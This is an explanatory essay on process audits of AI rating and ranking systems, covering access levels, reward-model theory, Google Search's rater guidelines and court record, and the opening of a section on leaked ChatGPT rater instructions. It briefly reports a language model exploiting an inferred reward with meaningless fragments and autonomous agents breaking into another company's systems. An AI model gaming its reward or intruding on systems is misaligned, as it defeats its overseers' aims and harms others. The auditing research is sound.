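# Process audits of rater guidelines, reward specifications and training pipelines

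## What a process audit inspects, and why outputs may not settle the question

Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots rate, rank or filter information by how good, relevant or reliable it is. Graders, the AI models that developers use to score the answers of other AI models, also make judgements about quality. A process audit examines how a system arrives at such judgements. The auditor reads the instructions that human raters follow and inspects the training data, the code, the records of training and the number engineers have set the system to increase. In an output audit, the auditor instead gives the system inputs and studies what it returns.

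Process audits and output tests can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A search engine tuned for clicks might return sound medical pages for every query an auditor tries, because on those queries the sound pages are also the popular ones.

### From purpose to output

Suppose a search company wants accurate pages to appear near the top when people ask whether two medicines are safe together. Problems can begin with this intended purpose, because the company also wants people to stay on the site and look at advertisements, and it may never have decided which aim takes priority when they conflict. The evidence would be in strategy memos and in the criteria managers use to approve product changes.

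Raters need more than a general goal to score a page, so the company writes guidelines that explain how. These tend to describe what a rater can see in a few minutes, such as the author's credentials or a tidy layout. A well-presented page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine might then earn full marks. Anyone with access to the guidelines could find this flaw by reading them.

Even faultless guidelines don't guarantee good rating data, the scores that raters actually give. Raters hurry, and most of them are not pharmacists, so their scores could mostly follow the length of the page. To check, an auditor needs the scores and the pages side by side, and preferably a second set of scores from experts.

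Nobody can rate every page on the web, so the company needs a number that a computer can work out for any page. Such a number is a proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the company really wants. Clicks and reading time are simple proxies. A reward model is a more elaborate one, a model that learns from raters' preferences to score new material. In the common version a rater sees two answers, A and B, and picks one. The model learns a score r for each answer so that

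P(rater picks A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and its weakness is that the scores will reflect anything that goes along with the raters' choices. If raters liked confident prose, confident prose scores well. Reading is not enough at this stage, since a reward model is a very long list of numbers. An auditor has to run it, for instance on pairs of pages with the same medical content in a confident and a hesitant tone. (A metric built from a simple formula is easier: the formula is in the code.)

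Engineers then train or tune the ranking system to raise the number, which makes it the optimisation target. Strong optimisation tends to find cases where raising the proxy no longer serves its purpose, and training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model may show when this began. A model can also learn something other than its specification, in which case the problem appears in the model but not in the records of the target.

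The output, the list of pages on the screen, comes last. Filters, manual overrides and special rules for medical topics may alter the model's results before they reach the user, and an auditor could see such changes only in the deployed code and its settings. An auditor who reads only the guidelines has examined something four steps removed from what the user sees.

### Kinds of access

How many of these stages an auditor can inspect depends on what the company hands over. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the standard vocabulary:

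- Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access is full access to the system: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activations, its gradients, and the ability to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the system, including methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

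White-box access does not include outside-the-box access. For example, the weights of a ranking model do not contain the rater guidelines. A process audit therefore relies mostly on outside-the-box access, but it also needs white-box access, or at least permission to run the components, to examine the reward model and the trained system.

Casper and colleagues identify several problems with audits limited to black-box access. There are so many possible inputs that auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter. Auditors cannot study components separately, so they cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter on top of it. A developer who knows the test can patch the answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its own judgement does little to help, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

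Their example of what inside access adds is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to pander to its user. With outputs alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander to conservatives or liberals. White-box access lets the auditor test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal activations. If none can, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not pander to the user's politics. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor leads. For instance, if the raters were an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which social biases to test for.

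Companies do not usually grant this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI developers still rely on public information and public products. When developers do provide more access, they use one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. European law gives some auditors firmer rights.

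### What a sample of queries can miss

Casper and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

Suppose one search ranker optimizes for accuracy and another for clicks, and they return different results on a share p of all queries. If an auditor tests the click-driven ranker on n random queries, the chance that every result matches what the accuracy-driven ranker would have returned is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that chance is about 37%. Bringing it below 5% takes about 3,000 queries, or about 30,000 if p is 0.01%. Yet even at p = 0.1%, a search engine that handled a billion queries a day would return the click-driven result for a million of them.

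This assumes that the auditor will recognise a disagreement between the two rankers when she sees one, which is generous, because she has only one of them in front of her and has to know independently which page is accurate. It also underestimates her by assuming that she samples only at random, which no sensible auditor would do. If she suspects that the ranker targets clicks, she will go straight to topics where sensational pages compete with dull, correct ones, and she may need only a few dozen queries. But she needs some reason to suspect this, and an internal document that names the metric would give her a very good one.

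### Different rewards, same behaviour

More queries will eventually find a rare disagreement between two objectives, but they can't distinguish objectives that lead to exactly the same behaviour. There is a precise result about when that happens.

It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting numerical rewards. The system is in a state s, takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most discounted reward on average. Now change the reward as follows:

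R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. The system gets a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with lower potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that R and R′ have the same optimal policies whatever Φ is. Each step subtracts what the previous step added for arriving in the current state, so over a whole path only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

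A bonus that doesn't cancel over a loop can change the best policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the proof, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on reaching a goal. If each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3 points, the bicycle does best by never reaching the goal. It gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it can repeat the loop forever for a profit of 1 each time. If the bonus is instead a difference in potential, the step back also forfeits 3 points, and the bicycle loses 2 points per loop, as it did without the bonus. The slides also include a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than adding a difference in potential or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may alter the best policy.

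For an auditor, the result means that two systems with different rewards can give the same answer to every query. In the sampling example's terms, p is zero, so the chance of a miss is 100% for every n. Watching the system learn may not reveal the difference either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with suitably adjusted estimates of each action's value. For a broad class of policies, an observer cannot tell the two learners apart.

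*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. Optimal behaviour leaves the most, because it can't reveal any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best in every state, a larger family than the potential-based changes. Comparisons by raters can do better, and raters who make mistakes can be more informative than raters who never do. If mistakes are more common when two options are close in value, their frequency reveals the size of the gap, while perfect raters reveal only the order. According to the paper, this depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes, but it gives companies a reason to keep each rater's vote and not only the majority verdict.

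Skalse and colleagues grant that the ambiguity often does not matter. If every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome, an auditor does not need to know which one is real. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose that showing a certain article leads half of its readers to read quietly and half to share it in anger. One reward gives 5 points in either case, while another gives 15 for an angry share and −5 for quiet reading. Both average 5, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. Then the audience changes and 90% of readers share in anger. The first reward still averages 5, but the second now averages 13, so a feed trained on it would start to favour the article. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the consequences of an action differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first perfectly can have any average value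 in the second.

These theorems describe idealised systems with a finite number of states and, in the worst case, perfectly optimal behaviour. Real rankers and chatbots are far from optimal, and an observer can learn more from a system that errs in a regular way. The results therefore rule out the assumption that enough outputs will always reveal an objective, but leave open the possibility that they sometimes will.

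### The case for outputs

Documents are still not better evidence than outputs in general. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, because people use only the trained system. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the choices made in training, and so can the same training procedure or architecture. An auditor who has studied all of these can still be wrong about the resulting model, whereas an answer to a query is evidence about that specific model. Cen and Alur add that queries expose few trade secrets and that the same test still works after the company has rebuilt its model.

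Outputs are enough to answer some questions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools concerns the rates at which a tool selects different groups, and Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs anything beyond queries to estimate a rate. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues also suggest this. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had a reasonably large model to analyse them with.

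Documents may be false or may describe a system that the company has since replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change models and the software around them. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ largely in how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

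The case for relying on outputs is weakest where it assumes that auditors query the same system that users get. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, and their own list of open problems includes making audits proof against manipulation. Goyal and colleagues tested a simple form of manipulation, in which a developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance at detecting the swaps, however many queries she had. Detection improved only as she saw more of the model's internals.

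Cen and Alur also accept that outputs cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. As I read the exchange, both camps want queries but disagree about how much else to demand.

A mismatch between the two kinds of evidence can help locate a fault. If the guidelines require accuracy but the outputs favour long pages, the fault probably lies in a stage between them.

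### Working back from behaviour to objective

Some researchers try to infer a model's objective from its behaviour and measure how much doubt remains. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this with language models whose objective they had set themselves. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. Then, without the classifier, they tried to recover the reward from pairs of completions of the same prompt, one by the retrained model and one by the original.

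The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that the retrained model's completion beats the other completion in each pair with the Bradley–Terry probability. It produces a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights rather than a single best set. A wide distribution means that many different objectives would explain the behaviour. The researchers fed in the pairs in five rounds, starting each round from the result of the previous one.

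On toxicity, the inferred reward scored the retrained model's completion higher in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion, where guessing would give 50%. On helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both. Bou and colleagues also used the inferred toxicity reward to train the original model again. With the first round's estimate, the model exploited the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. With estimates from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the real classifier.

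That is a real success for inference from behaviour, but much uncertainty remains. The inferred reward failed to pick the retrained model's text in about a quarter of pairs, although the texts in some of those pairs may have differed little. Five rounds produced a far narrower distribution than a single-round run, but accuracy was practically the same (75% against 76%), so the narrowing measures confidence more than correctness. If the true objective is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, the method could become confident about the wrong one. Bou and colleagues list the weighted-sum assumption among their limitations, along with the modest size of the models and the use of a classifier in place of human judgement. The method also needs the original model for comparison and text features from inside a language model, which an outsider with only a search box or a chat window would not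 have.

Any real case therefore raises three questions: what did people learn from the records about the system's actual objective, could they have learned it from the outputs alone, and what did they miss by relying on the records?

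## Google Search: the published rater guidelines and the court record

Outsiders know an unusual amount about how Google Search judges web pages, thanks to two sources. Google publishes the manual that its human raters follow, which describes a good search result. The court record from a lawsuit over Google's dominance of search, filed in 2020 by the US government and a group of states, shows what the company does with the raters' scores. The lawsuit made public internal documents, testimony and notes of interviews with engineers, though many passages are redacted. The court decided that Google had maintained monopolies and ruled on remedies in September 2025, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (December 2025).

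### What Google asks of its raters

The newest edition of the manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), dates from September 11, 2025 and runs to 182 pages. It was still current in October 2026, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Early editions leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and Google released the full text only in 2015. Companies that hire people to rate chatbot answers have mostly kept their instructions private. Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in 2023, including 7,000 in North America. Outside contractors employ all of them. Raters are expected to pass a test on the manual before they start.

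A typical task shows the rater a query, a language and region, and some results. The rater gives two kinds of score.

Raters should judge Page Quality on the page alone, ignoring the query. They first work out the page's purpose. A page gets the bottom grade, Lowest, if it is meant to harm or deceive people or is otherwise harmful, untrustworthy or spammy, whatever the author's credentials. Raters grade all other pages on how well they achieve their purpose, so a humour page can score as well as an encyclopedia. The scale runs through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps in between. Raters consider the effort, originality and skill that went into the main content and, for informational pages, its accuracy.

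They also apply four trust criteria, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand experience of the topic, such as having used the product under review.
- Expertise is the necessary knowledge or skill.
- Authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source.
- Trust is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

In its rater guidelines, Google treats trust as more important than experience, expertise and authoritativeness, which only support it. Google gives the example of a scammer who is experienced, expert and highly regarded among scammers, but whose page is still untrustworthy.

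Raters must research the site's reputation for every Page Quality task, and Google suggests using Google searches to do it, such as a search for IBM that excludes IBM's own site. This makes the check slightly circular, because if Google ranks news stories about a fraudulent shop too low, the raters who are supposed to notice bad results are less likely to find those stories. Google does warn raters not to rate a page highly just because it appears at the top of the results.

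Google's guidelines set higher standards for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, where content could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. To judge whether a topic is YMYL, raters can ask whether a careful person would consult an expert to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, a weather forecast might, and a list of music award winners does not. Advice on a clear YMYL topic must be accurate and agree with well-established expert consensus. Personal experience can still earn a high grade if it is safe and consistent with that consensus. For example, people in a forum can describe how they are coping with liver cancer treatment, but information about life expectancy under each treatment should come from experts.

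The September 2025 edition changed the civic part of this definition. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) prints both versions. The old category, "YMYL Society", covered topics that could harm groups of people, issues of public interest and trust in public institutions, followed by an "etc". The new one, "YMYL Government, Civics & Society", adds election and voting information and any other informational topic about government, civics or society that affects people's lives. A careful rater might already have counted elections as a matter of public interest, so the change may have made raters more consistent without raising the standard much. But "any other informational topics" is broad, and could subject pages on local planning rules, for example, to the strictest standards. Anyone can see and date the change by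 comparing the two editions, but its effect would have been hard to isolate from search results alone because Google altered other things that month.

Needs Met, the other score, measures how helpful a result is for a particular query. It runs from Fails to Meet through Slightly, Moderately and Highly Meets to Fully Meets. Google reserves Fully Meets for queries with one specific right result, such as the Amazon website for the query "amazon". The two scores can differ widely. In one of the manual's examples, a query about the number of octaves on a guitar returns a box with the number of octaves on a piano. The page behind the box is a good page about pianos and earns between Medium+ and High for quality, but the result is rated Fails to Meet.

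An informational result has to be accurate to earn a Highly Meets rating, and an extremely poor page normally fails. The one exception is when the user clearly wants to reach a particular website, which then gets Fully Meets however bad it is. Google therefore puts the user's wish ahead of the quality of the information, at least for this type of query.

These criteria don't reward clicks or advertising revenue. Ads don't affect a page's rating unless they interfere with using the page, and raters must turn off ad blockers so that they see what users see. The manual suggests that Google wants helpful and trustworthy results, but it can't show whether Google trains its ranking systems on the raters' scores.

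### Whether ratings affect rankings

Google has told the public that ratings "don't directly impact how a page or site appears in Search" but help the company measure how well its systems work. In the manual, Google more carefully tells raters that no single rating can directly affect how a page appears, and sensibly explains that people could never rate every page on the web. In May 2026 John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, added that the guidelines are not a guide to ranking, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026).

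The trial produced a more detailed account. Slides by Douglas Oard, a professor who testified against Google's expert, list the data behind six parts of the ranking system. He adapted the list from a slide Google's side had shown in court, so the two sides do not seem to have disagreed about it. "IS" stands for information satisfaction, the score Google calculates from ratings.

| Component | How Google uses rating data, according to Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* |
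|---|---|
| Navboost | Sets parameters by trying to maximise the IS ratings of the resulting rankings |
| RankBrain | Fine-tunes the model on IS ratings |
| DeepRank | Fine-tunes the model on IS ratings |
| QBST | Trains its integration into the ranking on ratings |
| Term Weighting | Trains its integration into the ranking on ratings |
| RankEmbedBERT | Trains the model on documents, queries, click logs and ratings |

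Notes from an interview with the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), suggest that the practice goes well beyond these six. Kim described how engineers build a signal, a number that feeds into a page's rank. For most signals, they take relevant data, such as the text of pages, users' clicks and labels from human raters, and run a regression, which finds the curve closest to the data. The notes are not a transcript, and one of Google's lawyers was on the call. Kim was mainly arguing that competitors could copy Google's work if they obtained its data, and mentioned rater labels only in passing, which makes that remark more believable than the claims about how easy the copying would be.

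The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025), the ruling on remedies, likewise lists RankEmbed's two main sources of data as search logs and human raters' scores.

A regression shows how Google's public statement can be true. Suppose engineers fit a signal with p adjustable parameters to n ratings by least squares, the standard method. If one rater had given a page one point more, the page's fitted score would rise by p/n points on average. With 20 parameters and 100,000 ratings (both numbers invented), the rise is 0.0002 of a point, too little to visibly move the page. The formula doesn't hold for a large neural network such as DeepRank, which can memorise individual examples, but one rating among very many would still usually have little effect.

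Suppose Google publishes a new edition of the manual, and all raters begin to grade a certain kind of page two points lower. When engineers refit the signal, the scores of such pages fall by up to two points, including those of pages no rater has seen. The size of the drop depends on how well the signal can tell these pages from others. The ratings as a whole help determine the order of results across the web, although a single rating has almost no effect.

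The manual's wording is therefore compatible with the evidence. Its next paragraph even hints at training by saying that ratings provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results. The shorter public version is harder to defend. It is true if "directly" means that Google does not look up a page's rating to rank that page, but the following sentence, about measurement, gives the impression that ratings only test the system, when they also train it.

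Mueller's remark is right in that the guidelines contain no signals or weights, but Google also gives website owners the raters' criteria. In October 2026 it added the tests for effort, originality, skill and accuracy to its advice on creating helpful pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. A month later it opened a hub for information about its ranking systems, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*. These resources are useful, but only a lawsuit made public what six of the components are trained on.

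No one could have learned this from the search results, which look the same whether an engineer picked the parameters by hand or fitted them to ratings.

### How the IS score works

IS runs from 0 to 100. Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines those scores across a sample of queries. The version at issue in the trial was IS4@5, which counts the top five positions on the page, whether they hold ordinary links or search features such as a weather box or a panel of images.

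The positions do not count equally. Oard's slides give weights of 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, which is 1 divided by the position. If rₖ is the rating of the result in position k, on a scale of 0 to 100, the score for one query would be

IS = (1·r₁ + 0.50·r₂ + 0.33·r₃ + 0.25·r₄ + 0.20·r₅) / 2.28

Dividing by 2.28, the sum of the weights, is an assumption that keeps the score between 0 and 100. The slides do not show how Google combines the two slider values into a single rating.

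In an invented example, five results for a query about whether two medicines are safe together are rated 90, 80, 60, 40 and 70 from top to bottom. The weighted sum is 90 + 40 + 19.8 + 10 + 14 = 173.8, and the score is about 76. If the page rated 40 moves to the top and the three above it each drop one place, the weighted sum becomes 40 + 45 + 26.4 + 15 + 14 = 140.4, and the score falls to about 62. The top position has 44% of the total weight and the fifth has only 9%, so a bad page lowers the score most when it is in first place.

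The mistake does greatly lower the score for that query. If it occurred on one query in a thousand and all queries counted equally, the overall score would fall by 0.015. Google could hardly notice that change, although a great many users would see the mistake. A page's rating also can't go below zero, however dangerous the page is, so the worst medical advice lowers the score no more than a useless answer about guitars. The stricter standards for YMYL topics make it easier for raters to give the lowest rating, but don't let them go below it. Google's engineers do look at individual queries with low scores, which is a better way to find such cases than looking at the average.

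Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified that IS would fall by roughly half a point if Google removed Wikipedia from its index entirely. He meant that half a point is a lot. The number is small because IS is an average across queries. Wikipedia does not appear in the top five for every query, and when it is removed, the next page moves up and may be nearly as good. If removing it lowered IS by 2.5 points on a fifth of queries and changed nothing on the rest (these numbers are again invented), the average would fall by half a point.

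Google uses the score to decide which changes to make as well as to train models. In 2023 it ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons in which raters saw results with and without a proposed change, and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. These led to 4,781 launches, according to company figures that Rijo cites.

### The dispute between Fox and Oard

The most detailed public argument about IS arose from a question about competition. The government's side argued that Google's vast data on user behaviour gave it an advantage rivals could not match. Google's lawyers asked their expert witness, Edward Fox, to test how much the quality of Google's results depends on the volume of this data.

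Fox's experiment used a frozen copy of Google's search system. Google retrained six components with less user data, and Fox compared the two versions' IS4@5 scores. They differed by 0.113 ± 0.117 points, while the gap between Google and Microsoft's Bing was 3.924 ± 0.328 points. The reduction in user data accounted for about 3% of that gap, and Fox said under questioning that user interaction data did not explain the other 97%.

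Measured in Nayak's unit, the Wikipedia, Google lost less than a quarter of a unit from the retraining, while Bing trailed Google by almost eight units. The uncertainty in Fox's measurement is as large as the measured loss, so the true effect in this experiment could be zero or about twice that loss. Even twice the loss would be 6% of the gap between Google and Bing.

Oard argued that the experiment left out some benefits of user data, that it compared the benefits it did measure with a gap that was too large, and that no experiment of this kind could measure certain other benefits.

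Google had chosen the six components for their expected effect on the ranking of ordinary web links, not on indexing, spelling correction, search features or the layout of the whole page. Glue, a system that depends heavily on user data, combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to decide whether and where a search feature appears. According to Oard, Fox never stated that Google had retrained Glue.

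This matters because IS4@5 counts features as well as links. Suppose two features hold the top two positions in both versions of Google. The links then occupy positions three to five, which together carry 34% of the weight. If losing user data made each of those links 3 points worse, the score would fall by only 1 point. According to an internal Google document from 2017, web links make up only a small part of the results page for many queries.

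Oard also thought the 3.924-point gap overstated Google's lead. His main reason was that Google was "teaching to the test". Google trains its ranking components on IS ratings, then uses IS to compare itself with Bing, which does not train on them. If raters have a harmless preference, such as one for a certain page layout, Google's models can learn it and raise Google's score without making its results more useful.

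The objection is sound, but the size of the error is still unknown. Training on ratings also teaches a model what raters get right, and that part of the gain is real. Google's lead is inflated only to the extent that raters make consistent mistakes. Measuring the inflation would take a separate test, such as one scored by subject experts whose ratings Google had never used in training.

Teaching to the test may also have affected the retraining experiment, in a way that would help Oard's argument. When Google retrained the components with less user data, most of them were still tuned to IS ratings. Tuning could have recovered some of the lost IS points even where users would have been worse off. The measured difference of 0.113 would then understate the real difference in quality.

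Another objection was that Google's raters judge all results as they appear on a mobile device. A Google document from 2020 described the company's desktop results as comparable to Bing's. When a lawyer asked Fox about the likely gap on desktop, he said he knew only that Google had decided some years earlier to run all rater experiments on mobile. The headline gap may therefore be badly wrong for desktop users.

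Google also had trouble collecting Bing's results fairly. Another document from 2020 compares two methods of doing so. When Google copied Bing's full results page, Bing did not know the user's location, which made Google look much better. When raters used live links, both engines knew the location, but Bing showed maps and listings while Google showed only plain links, which put Google at a disadvantage. The document is good evidence that the comparison depends on the method, but not that every error favoured Google.

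The experiment could not measure some benefits of user data. Engineers study queries to find weaknesses and think of improvements, but a frozen system cannot show improvements that nobody has made yet. It also cannot show the value of fresh data. Instant Glue, a version of Google's Glue, uses only the last 24 hours of activity and lags by about ten minutes. Oard gives the example of the query "nice pictures" on the day of the attack in Nice, France. Most people wanted news of the city that day, and Instant Glue would suppress the usual panel of pleasant images.

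Oard showed that the 3% figure is much less certain than it looks. It's harder to show that user data explains most of Google's lead as measured by IS. If correcting for his objections doubled the measured effect and halved the gap, user data would account for about 12% of the smaller gap. To explain half of that smaller gap, the effect would have to be almost nine times what Fox measured. It could be that large if the omitted systems and years of engineering ideas contribute enough, but the experiment gives no way to estimate their contribution, and the figures that might help, such as Oard's results for rare queries, are blacked out.

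For an audit of quality judgements, the more important result is that both experts relied on a score produced by one of the companies they were comparing. An outsider with only the two search pages could have run a fairer comparison on desktop, but she could not have retrained six components or found out that one engine had been trained on the scores used to judge it.

### What the raters get wrong, and why Google does not simply use clicks

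Google employees knew that ratings were imperfect. In internal documents from 2018 and 2021, included in Oard's slides, they wrote that raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge how popular something is, and undervalue fresh results when a query calls for them, perhaps because they pay too little attention to freshness or don't know what was happening when the user searched. For example, a rater given the query "nice pictures" some weeks after the attack could easily have preferred pictures of the beach.

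The manual tells raters to assume that users want current information, so the problem with freshness is a gap between the guidelines and the rating data, and reading the guidelines alone would not reveal it. Part of this gap may come from the rating procedure. Because ratings take time, Google tells raters not to mark down a box of live information, such as a share price, for being out of date. This avoids penalizing the system for the delay, but it means these ratings cannot show whether a box was stale when a user saw it.

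In another internal document, from 2021, Google describes IS, its main measure, as "an approximation of user utility" and tells staff to look for real value to users, supported by other metrics.

The interview notes *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) list two reasons for not simply predicting clicks: people can easily manipulate them, and they are a poor proxy for a better user experience. Clicks would otherwise be the obvious alternative, because they are plentiful, cost almost nothing to collect, and come from the people who wanted the information.

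The notes also describe a problem with an early signal that compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google showed it. Links near the top get more clicks partly because more users look at them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of users look at the first link and half of those click it, while 40% look at the second and 60% of those click it. The first link gets clicks from 40% of users and the second from 24%, although users who look at the second link are more likely to click it. A system that ranked by raw clicks would keep the first link on top, and the extra clicks it got there would seem to confirm the ranking. A Google engineer developed a version of the signal that corrects for a link's position.

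Google still uses clicks, however. Navboost is essentially a large table of how often users clicked on a particular document after a particular query over the last 13 months, split by location and device. Kim's notes list clicks as one of three fundamental signals of how well a page matches a query, alongside links from other pages and the words on the page. The click signal has historically measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results.

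Navboost uses clicks as an input, but engineers set its parameters to maximise IS, not clicks. If people often click on a sensational page that raters dislike, this tuning can reduce the weight the system gives to clicks in such cases. Tuning for clicks would instead reward the page for being sensational. Facebook, by contrast, tuned its feed directly for engagement when it gave points to comments and reactions.

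RankEmbed's training target is less clear. The model turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how closely the lists match. This is very fast and works well for common queries but can work poorly for rare ones. Google trains RankEmbed on both click logs and ratings, so clicks may be part of what it learns to predict. Neither the slides nor the interview notes explain how Google balances the two, so an auditor would need the training code to find out.

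She would also need to know how Google turns the individual signals into a ranking. According to Nayak's notes, Google uses more than 100 raw signals, takes weighted sums of their logarithms to form a smaller number of top-level signals, and combines those into a final score. Programs that Google calls twiddlers then reorder the results. The public record contains almost none of the weights. Kim noted a similar gap in an earlier leak of Google documents, which named ranking components but left out the curves and thresholds. Kim thinks the documents alone are not enough to work out how the system behaves, but that the data probably is.

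Anyone could see some of Google Search's worst failures in its results, without the rater guidelines or the court record. Press reports revealed that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier, and Google then changed its systems to put reliable results first. Around 2008, users were running into content farms, sites that paid students 50 cents an article to produce thousands of pages on every topic, and Google set up a page quality team in response. The records help explain these failures. For example, one signal counted links to a page as a sign of quality, which advertisers exploited.

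### Query volume as a business target

Emails from early 2019, which became exhibits in the case, are the evidence that comes closest to a hidden objective, though they do not concern raters. They show that Google's advertising executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling short of its target. Part of the discussion was about the number of queries, since more searches mean more opportunities to show advertisements. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, objected that his team was becoming too involved with revenue. He also pointed out that Google could easily get more queries in the short term by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements.

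He identifies the flaw in using query volume to measure quality. People search more when they find the service useful, but also when their first search fails. Someone who needs three searches to learn whether two medicines are safe to take together adds three queries to the count. In this case, IS would fall while the business metric would rise.

In 2024 the writer Ed Zitron used the emails to argue that the pursuit of growth had damaged Google Search. Google replied that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results and that a major ranking update in March 2019, which Zitron had linked to the dispute, was meant to improve quality. That reply answers a charge that advertisers or advertising software influence the ranking, but it does not quite address Gomes's concern that a target for query growth might influence what the search team chose to build, even without any advertising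 system affecting the results.

IS is best described as an acknowledged proxy. The manual's criteria mostly fit Google's stated purpose of giving people helpful and reliable results, and the company's internal documents warn staff about errors in the score. Training on the score makes those errors more consequential. For fresh news, the target departs from the purpose, because a model trained only on ratings would undervalue recent pages. Google has other signals to counteract this. The exhibits don't make clear how well those signals work, but there is no sign that anyone wanted stale results. The decision to rate only on mobile is more questionable, because it makes the score a measure of phone users' satisfaction, and Google then presented it in court as a measure of search quality.

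Query growth would be a misaligned objective if it guided ranking, since Google could increase queries by serving people badly. The emails prove that executives cared about query growth and that the head of search saw this danger, but they do not show that Google trained any component to produce more queries or launched any change for that purpose.

Engineers can train every component on IS and still end up with a different objective if managers approve only changes that also raise the number of searches. Oard's slides show that Google's launch decisions draw on user data and that live experiments have their own metrics, but the details of those metrics are blacked out. To find out whether this happened at Google, an auditor would ask for the records of launches from 2019 and check how often Google approved a change that raised queries and lowered IS.

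## Leaked instructions for people who rate chatbot answers

Most of what outsiders know about how people rate chatbot answers comes from leaks. A worker shows a journalist some of the instructions, and the journalist publishes a few sentences. Unlike in the Google case, there is usually no testimony explaining what the company does with the scores.

The most detailed recent leak concerns ChatGPT. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real users' conversations and rating the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the conversations, and interviewed a person who works with them.

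### What OpenAI asks of the raters

A contractor on Project Lily picks a task from a dashboard and then works through three steps:

1. She reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. She sees no username, but she may get a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT for in the past.
2. She summarises what she believes the user wants.
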